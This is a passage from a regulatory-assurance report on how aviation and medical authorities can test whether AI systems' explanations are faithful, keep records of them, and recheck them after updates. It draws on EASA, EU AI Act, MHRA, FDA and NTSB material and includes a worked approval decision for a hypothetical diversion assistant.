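| 7. Decide | Approval, approval with limits, or refusal | A separate verdict on each claim |

### The first meeting

The questions in EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities would make a good agenda. They cover the intended function, the safety impact, the data and model, the human role, monitoring in service, and the expertise and access the authority needs. One question is what the system should not be used for. The diversion assistant's manufacturer might answer that it is unsuitable for aircraft with damaged landing gear, because the training records include no such flights. EASA suggests getting descriptions like this before discussing a route to approval, and holding early, non-binding talks to avoid surprises.

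The list has little on explanations. It covers how the applicant has addressed them, along with alerts, overrides and training, but not whether they are true. A reviewer should also ask who will read each explanation, what decision that person will use it to make, and what test result would show it to be false.

The applicant can then turn the answers into claims. For the cockpit display, one might be "if the stated factor changed by the stated amount, B would no longer rank first". The applicant should also mark the claims the safety case depends on, since those need the most evidence.

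A standard template could help developers write "explainability statements", which describe in plain language how a product reaches its outputs. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that regulators, clinicians and developers suggested an official one at a meeting in March 2025. They found that existing statements include too little about how users will interpret the information. A template would make products easier to compare, but a completed one is of little use to a reviewer unless each claim in it refers to a test.

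### Pass marks and their consequences

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The same approach would suit explanations. Before testing starts, the applicant would give the reviewer a dated plan with the measure for each claim, the pass mark, and the consequence of missing it, which might be refusal, a narrower approval or a request for more evidence. The two sides can agree on this much more easily early on than after the applicant has spent years on the product and missed a mark by one percentage point.

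Pass marks need a practical justification as well as a statistical one. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) makes this point about performance thresholds for medical AI. A fall from 94% to 93.5% over 100,000 simulated flights would be statistically clear but might make no difference to safety, while a fall to 80% could easily go unnoticed if only 20 flights were simulated.

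The applicant should know the standard but not the test cases. The reviewer can also keep one kind of test undisclosed, as long as it tests a claim the applicant has agreed to support.

### How much access to ask for

The file should include the rule for selecting test cases, the results of every run, and the exact versions of the model and the explanation software. Documents alone can't show that an explanation is faithful, so for any claim that matters, the reviewer also needs a test version of the running system, which is enough for many useful tests.

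The European Commission's *Annex VII*, the part of the AI Act on assessment by notified bodies, grants access in stages. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can request the model and its parameters, including the weights, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. These access and testing powers will also cover medical devices when the high-risk rules reach them in August 2028.

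This order protects trade secrets, but it makes explanations harder to check early. Randomising a model's weights is a quick early test of a saliency map, but a notified body can't get the weights at that stage. It can instead require the manufacturer to run the test and supply the results, ideally with an assessor watching.

In aviation, EASA's list leaves the authority and the applicant to discuss access. They should settle it at the first meeting, because the applicant may have to provide for it in its contracts with suppliers.

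### Rerunning cases the applicant has not seen

The applicant can do most of the testing, but someone else should choose some of the cases. Suppose the manufacturer reports that a longer journey to hospital moved an airport out of first place in 94% of simulated emergencies. The authority prepares 100 new emergencies of the same kind and repeats the test. If the true rate were 94%, the airport would lose first place in 88 or fewer of them less than 2% of the time. Such a result would suggest that the applicant's cases were unusually easy, or that the developers had tuned the system to them.

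A random sample will contain few cases from rare conditions, so the reviewer should add cases from the conditions where the applicant has the least evidence, such as small airports in winter, and report them separately.

An authority is the most independent tester but may lack the tools. A notified body knows the product type, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. An independent laboratory can supply specialist skills to either, if it gets its test cases from the reviewer, not the applicant.

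Independent cases can be hard to find, particularly in medicine. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from an association of notified bodies, says these bodies may need high-quality, well-documented independent data for additional testing. MHRA concludes that benchmark data for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development work, but does not settle who would own and maintain them. For the assistant, the authority could commission new simulated flights, which is much easier than collecting new brain scans.

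Letting another AI system judge the explanations is risky. In one UK trial, a language model that graded radiology reports scored poor-quality human writing inconsistently. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) warns that one language model judging another may reinforce its errors instead of catching them. An AI judge could still sort thousands of explanations for human attention, if people check a sample of those it passes as well as those it rejects.

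### The user trial, and what official pilots have found

The reviewer should compare the user trial with the agreed plan and check that participants saw the display the manufacturer intends to sell, that the wrong advice they were shown came from the system's real failures, and that the results include everyone who started. If the applicant offers just a survey, the reviewer has evidence only of what users like.

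The AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA explores unresolved regulatory questions with manufacturers, is the closest official rehearsal of such a review. Four companies completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025. One of them, OncoFlow, makes software that helps hospital teams choose cancer treatments. The company used SHAP and LIME to show which clinical details influenced the software's output, and clinicians judged whether the extracted information was meaningful and trustworthy. In a separate survey of 16 clinicians, 75% said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without supporting reasons.

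The pilot shows that a manufacturer can produce such explanations and that clinicians want them. It did not test whether the explanations were faithful, or compare clinicians' decisions with and without them. MHRA did not review the companies' technical files or see the test data, because it aimed to find regulatory problems, not to assess the products. The later steps of a review, which are the most difficult, therefore remain largely untested.

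The second phase, which ended in March 2026, produced a kind of explanation that is easier to check. Panakeia, whose software analyses images of bowel tissue for signs of cancer, linked the software's outputs to measurements of the tissue and tumour instead of relying only on a heat map. An assessor can repeat those measurements, but they could be correct without being the reason for the output, so a reviewer would still want to see how the output changes when those features change.

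Similar trials may follow in other sectors. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, member states that have adopted a framework for real-world testing can allow such tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars and trains. The tests check the AI against the AI Act's requirements, including those on interpretation.

### Components from a foundation model supplier

Foundation models are large general models that other companies build into their products. Suppose the version of the assistant that writes its own reasons uses a language model of this kind, rented from a supplier. The aircraft manufacturer is still the applicant and has to support every claim, even though it did not build the model and may not be allowed to inspect it.

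The reviewer should first ask whether the model can change. Companies in the Airlock's second phase found that third-party models can alter what a product does without any clear change event. The plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts discharge summaries, lists a change of foundation model as a controlled change and classes it as major or minor partly by whether the new model belongs to the same family. For a cockpit, the manufacturer should have a fixed version that the supplier cannot alter or withdraw without notice.

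Another problem is that the supplier may already have trained the model on the test data. MHRA found this in a Philips project, which tested synthetic radiology reports using a hospital dataset that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been trained on. Applicants often can't find out what data a supplier used. The safest remedy is to test on cases created after the model's training ended.

Article 25 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The FDA has suggested a confidential supplier file, which could give reviewers more information. If the supplier refuses both, the reviewer can still test the finished product from the outside. If that is impossible, for example because the supplier keeps changing the model, the reviewer should accept no claim about the model's explanations.

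### Matching the effort to the risk

EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It gives the example of AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if a safety activity relies on unverified outputs. A reviewer could treat explanations in the same way:

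| What depends on the explanation | Access | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the safety case | Documents | Check that the display does not present background facts as reasons |
| A user's decision, but another check would catch a mistake | Running system | A rerun of about 60 cases and a usability test |
| A safety claim, with no other check | Running system and data, plus the weights if other tests leave doubt | A larger independent rerun weighted towards rare conditions, and a randomised user trial |

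Sixty cases without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. That level of assurance may be adequate when the crew can check a stated fuel margin against the flight computer, but not when the explanation is their only warning.

### How reviews go wrong

Hand-picked examples are probably the easiest fault to spot. The file contains 20 sensible explanations, all from clear-cut cases, but no rule for how the applicant chose them. The reviewer should ask for the complete list of runs and choose 20 from it.

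An explanation tuned to the announced test does much worse on the one held back. A large gap can also appear when nobody intends to mislead, as it did in the Airlock's second phase. Tortus AI, which makes software that writes up medical consultations, added a guardrail against malicious instructions. The guardrail significantly reduced out-of-scope output in offline tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the system.

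When an applicant sets pass marks after the test, there is no dated plan, and the marks tend to sit just below the result. Loosening a definition after the test can have the same effect.

A reviewer can also assume that an explanation is faithful because experts agree with it. Gigiu's *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), which proposes adding explanations to NHS safety files, would use SHAP or LIME to help validate a system by showing that its reasoning matches clinical expectations. The false message about the hospital with a cardiac unit would pass that check because it matches what a pilot expects. Disagreement with experts is still a good reason to investigate.

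The most serious mistake is to treat a good explanation as proof that the system is safe. To check for this, the reviewer can cross out every explanation in the safety case and see which performance claims no longer have any evidence.

### Do authorities have the staff?

Many authorities would struggle to carry out this procedure for every system. The European Union says it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. As a stopgap, notified bodies for medical devices and other products can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions from 27 July 2026 until January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply. A device maker should ask when its notified body expects to be designated under the AI Act itself.

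The UK has similar limits. The Airlock's second phase took on seven of 51 applicants, and its independent evaluation recommended more in-house technical AI expertise.

Staff shortages justify setting priorities, but not accepting explanations unchecked. The applicant pays for most of the work, including the user trial, and rerunning 100 cases on a working test system should take days. Authorities can share laboratories and test cases. EASA suggests a cross-disciplinary group within each authority, covering fields such as certification, data, law and human factors. The Omnibus introduces codes for types of AI technology, so that a notified body's designation shows which types it is competent to assess.

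A small authority will still be unable to carry out some reviews, especially those that need analysis of a model's weights. It should give no credit in the safety argument to an explanation it cannot test. The applicant can then narrow the intended use, add conventional protection or pay for an independent assessment. Under this rule, a shortage of reviewers would slow or limit approvals.

### Decision record for the diversion assistant

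**Use:** Advice to airline crews on where to divert. The crew decides (Level 1B).

**Explanations for:** The authority, pilots and accident investigators.

Version A uses a trained ranking model and gives reasons in fixed sentences. Version B uses a rented language model that writes both the ranking and the reasons.

**Access:** Documents, training records and a test version of each product. The authority did not need the weights.

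System A ranked an acceptable airport first in 970 of 1,000 simulated diversions, compared with 880 for a readable points system. In the other 30, conventional software added to the system blocked every unsafe airport that System A had ranked first.

| Claim | Pass mark set before testing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: time to hospital strongly affects the ranking in medical emergencies | 30 extra minutes cost first place in at least 90% of cases, for every type of airport and season | 940 of 1,000 overall, but 11 of 20 at small airports in winter | Accepted, except for small airports in winter |
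| A: the same holds for unseen cases | At least 89 of 100, outside the excluded conditions | 93 of 100 | Accepted |
| A: reasons help crews reject wrong advice | Significantly less wrong advice accepted | 73 of 290 (25%) with reasons, 116 of 290 (40%) without | Accepted |
| A: reasons do not make crews reject right advice | Rule out a rise of more than five points | 104 of 870 (12%) with reasons, 87 of 870 (10%) without; a rise of about eight points remains possible | Not shown |
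| A: crews with reasons do not accept an airport they cannot safely reach | No cases in the trial | None among 29 crews | Met, but too few crews to rely on |
| B: the reasons name a commercial note when it changed the ranking | Whole 95% interval above 80% | 170 of 200 (85%), interval 79% to 89% | Failed |

**Decision:** Version B refused. Version A approved with these conditions:

1. The approval excludes small airports in winter until new evidence meets the first pass mark there.
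2. Conventional software removes any airport with a closed or inadequate runway, or where the aircraft would land below its fuel reserve. The safety assessment takes no credit for crews noticing these errors.
3. The display shows the journey time to a suitable hospital beside every airport.
4. The display presents a factor as a reason only if the software has confirmed its effect by rerunning the model.
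5. The model receives no commercial notes from the airline.
6. The applicant tests 45 more crews in each group to settle the fourth claim. Until then, training warns pilots that the reasons may lead them to reject good advice.
7. The approval covers only the tested versions of the model, the explanation software and the display.

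## Keeping records and rechecking explanations after approval

The diversion assistant's approval covers only the versions that the authority tested. In service, crews will face situations that nobody simulated, and the manufacturer will eventually want to release an update. If a flight goes wrong, investigators will need to know what the assistant showed the crew and why, which they can learn only if the aircraft recorded the right data.

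### What EASA expects an aircraft to record

Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. Under EXP-08, this data should include the results of the monitoring functions, which check whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system starts, and continue until the system stops.

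EASA distinguishes three uses of the data:

| Use | Who needs the data | What the data must make possible | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety in operation | The airline | Detecting departures from expected behaviour, and following trends | Not needed |
| Continuing safety assessment | The applicant | The same, including drift of the inputs away from the conditions assumed at approval | Not needed |
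| Official accident investigation | The investigation body | Reconstructing inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew in order | Needed on board an aircraft |

For the first two uses, the data should show what each deviation was, when it happened and how severe it was. An airline might notice that crews on one route reject the assistant's first choice unusually often. The manufacturer might notice that weather reports are now 40 minutes old on average when they reach the model, compared with ten minutes in the training records. Diversions are rare, so the manufacturer would probably have to pool several airlines' data to see a trend.

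An accident investigator also has to find out whether communication between the system and the crew broke down. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings, or images of what the user did at the workstation. The memory has to keep its contents for long periods without power, and the applicant should supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a form people can analyse.

One recording system can serve several uses. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to storage inside the AI system. This seems wise, because a fault that disabled the system might also destroy records stored inside it.

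### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. This requirement applies from the same dates as Articles 13 and 14.

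The Act sets a minimum list of data only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute advises providers to use the risk assessment and the intended purpose to decide what to record. This gives providers a lot of discretion. For example, the maker of the stroke software could log the time and score of every scan but omit the region the software marked, although an investigator would want to know whether the marks drew the radiologist's attention to the wrong place.

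Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, says that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and that providers must keep their documentation for ten years. A provider that kept records only for the minimum periods could still have the documentation for an old version long after deleting the logs of what that version did.

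Six months is too short a time to keep records for most safety-critical uses. A hospital may discover a missed stroke only when the patient has another one, and accident investigations often take much longer. Because the retention period must suit the system's purpose, a reviewer has grounds to ask for a longer one.

### What automated vehicles must store

Most new cars already have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The UN regulation on these recorders excludes the location, date, time and information about the driver. The remaining data is suited to studying how cars protect their occupants, but it reveals little about why an automated system acted as it did.

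Automated vehicles therefore need a second kind of recorder, a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its purpose, according to a UN framework document quoted in Doherty (2021), is to establish the cause of any crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. If nobody is driving, the system "could be the only witness of a collision event", as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) puts it.

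GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data that a vehicle stores. The first is time-stamped events, including switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and fallback responses. The second is continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision or similar trigger. The annexes to the UN's two texts on automated driving now contain these provisions. An April proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN forum changed the recording specifications again in June, so manufacturers should work from the final text.

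These provisions apply to vehicles that drive themselves. In the United States, no federal rule requires a car to record the operation of a system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Two crashes in 2024 showed how the lack of such a rule can affect investigations.

### Two crashes and their records

Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in 2024, one in San Antonio on 24 February and the other in Philadelphia on 3 March. The crashes killed three people. Both cars were in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

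Each car had several recording modules. The most useful for explaining the automation stores what the sensors detected, the system's confidence level, and whether it requested a warning or braking. In San Antonio, this module recorded nothing about the crash, which Ford suggested was due to a sudden loss of power. Other modules showed that the driver had looked mostly at the central screen in the last five seconds, and that automatic braking was switched on but the car never requested it. Investigators could therefore explain the driver's failure to react much better than the car's. They did not know whether any sensor had detected the stationary vehicle, or how the system had classified it.

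In Philadelphia the module worked, and saved five readings a second for the last two seconds:

| Time before impact | What the module recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle, probably one swerving around the stopped cars |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with confidence 0 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Last 0.2 seconds | A request for a collision warning |

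The car did not brake because the recorded confidence was zero and automatic braking required 5. The forward camera had detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar. Radar can mistake bridges and other fixed objects for hazards, and the system may not have accepted a radar signal alone as a reason for emergency braking. This local explanation is plausible, but the investigators had to infer it because the record did not show why confidence was zero.

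It also does not show whether the driver received the warning, because the module records that a warning was requested, but not whether it was given. Two seconds of data were not enough to establish when the swerving vehicle first revealed the stopped cars.

In both crashes, the driver-monitoring software classed the driver as attentive. In Philadelphia it did so with high confidence because the driver's eyes faced forward, but one stored photograph showed her holding what looked like a phone in her line of sight. Without that photograph, investigators would have had only the software's classification, which was probably wrong. A recorder should therefore keep some of the raw input as well as the system's interpretation of it.

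Ford had to retrieve and decrypt much of the data for the investigators. A manufacturer can recheck its explanations against an accident only if it knows the accident happened. Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum after nearly two weeks, and of the second from the NTSB after about a month, because the data its cars sent to it did not include airbag deployment. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving driver-supervised automation to the US road safety agency, while Tesla, which detects most of its incidents through its cars' data links, reported 2,439. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain a gap that large.

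In April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that new cars with such systems notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and record at least whether the system was available, whether it engaged or blocked engagement, and any alerts or faults. The list omits what the sensors detected and the system's confidence level, the entries that best explained the lack of braking in Philadelphia. Manufacturers would be wise to record these too.

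### What the diversion assistant should record

Suppose a crew follows the assistant's advice to fly to airport B, and the passenger's condition worsens on the way. Engineers take the inputs and ranking from the recorder and run the same inputs through the current model, which ranks airport A first. If the manufacturer has updated the model since the flight and the record doesn't identify the version, the engineers can't tell whether the old model made a mistake or the recorder lost part of the input.

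| What to record | Why inputs and outputs are not enough without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, the explanation software and the airport data | A rerun on another version may give a different ranking or reason |
| Missing inputs, and the age of each weather report | The model may have filled a gap with a typical value |
| Confidence and any out-of-limits warning | The ranking alone does not show that the system had signalled doubt |
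| The explanation exactly as displayed, with the time | Software may produce a different explanation when it runs again |
| What the crew opened, dismissed and selected | A warning that nobody read needs a different remedy from one that never appeared |

EASA's anticipated means of compliance for EXP-09 do not list the model version, but an applicant could hardly reconstruct the system's operation accurately without it. For the AI Act, the appliedAI Institute goes further by linking record-keeping to identifiers for the datasets and the training run. An investigator could use these identifiers to trace a bad ranking back to the training data that contributed to it.

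The manufacturer also has to keep a working copy of every version that has been in service. If it rents a language model, the supplier may withdraw the old version, and only the stored text may remain. That text would show what the crew read, but no one could test whether it was faithful.

### How an update can make a tested explanation false

An update can leave a system's accuracy unchanged and still make its explanations wrong. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the assistant, and the new version still ranks an acceptable airport first in 970 of 1,000 simulated diversions. In 150 of those cases, the ranking now depends mainly on runway length instead of time to hospital. If the reasons on the display come from a surrogate model that engineers fitted to the old version, the display will keep giving time to hospital as the main reason. The pilots' manual and what crews learned in the simulator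 will also be wrong.

An easy way to catch this is to run both versions on the same cases and compare their rankings and explanations. The most suspicious cases are those where the ranking changed but the explanation did not.

EASA's Concept Paper sets out which objectives apply again when a developer reuses a trained model. For a new application, all the objectives from EXP-01 to EXP-09 apply again. For a new installation or development environment, the applicant revisits the explanation methods, confidence, monitoring and recording. For a move to new computing hardware, EASA expects the explanation methods to stay the same and only the other three to need renewed work. The list does not cover retraining on new data or the objectives for pilots' explanations. Since retraining can change what a model relies on, an applicant should treat a retrained model as a new one.

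### Change control plans for medical devices

Makers of medical AI often want to update their models regularly, and a full FDA submission for every update would be slow. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which is final but non-binding FDA guidance, describes an alternative. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan that sets out the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* points out.

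*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance covers labelling duties for devices with a plan. The FDA's own summary does not mention explanations, but the plan must include validation, so a reviewer can ask for explanations to be retested as part of it.

Suppose the maker of the stroke software plans to retrain it every year on scans from new machines, and to release each version that still finds at least 90 of 100 strokes. A new version could pass even if the regions it marks no longer drive its score, or if a score of 0.8 now means a different chance of stroke. The plan should include the masking test and a check that scores still mean the same chance of stroke, each with a threshold for passing. It should also commit the maker to telling radiologists when the meaning of a score or a marked region has changed. The reviewer should raise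 this at the original submission, because the FDA may not examine later versions before hospitals use them.

### Which tests to repeat

In most cases, tests of faithfulness need repeating after a change to the model, its inputs or the explanation software, and tests with users need repeating after a change to the display, its users or the mistakes they have to catch.

| Change | Tests of faithfulness | Tests with users |
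|---|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the display | Check that the new words still match the computed reason | Usability test, plus the randomised trial if the safety case relies on users catching errors |
| Explanation software | All | Usability test if the display looks different |
| Retrained or replaced model, including a supplier's new version | All, plus the confidence figures | Randomised trial if the safety case relies on it and the errors or reasons differ noticeably |
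| New or altered data feed | Input changes and planted cues in that feed, plus out-of-limits warnings | Only if users see something new |
| Same model on new hardware | Rerun stored cases, and continue only if the results differ | None if the results and response times match |
| Wider operating conditions | All, in the new conditions | Cases from the new conditions |
| New group of users | None | Usability test, plus the trial if the safety case relies on it |

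Explanations also need rechecking when the product has not changed, because the conditions in which it is used can change. Hospitals close, and airlines add routes to regions that the training records barely cover. Every few months, the manufacturer could rerun a sample of recorded diversions, altering the input shown as the reason for each one, and check whether the ranking still changes.

If the explanations fail a recheck in service, the manufacturer may be able to switch off the stated reasons and leave the facts about each airport on the screen. That is enough only if the safety case does not depend on the reasons. If it does, the authority must decide whether crews may keep using the assistant until the manufacturer corrects it.
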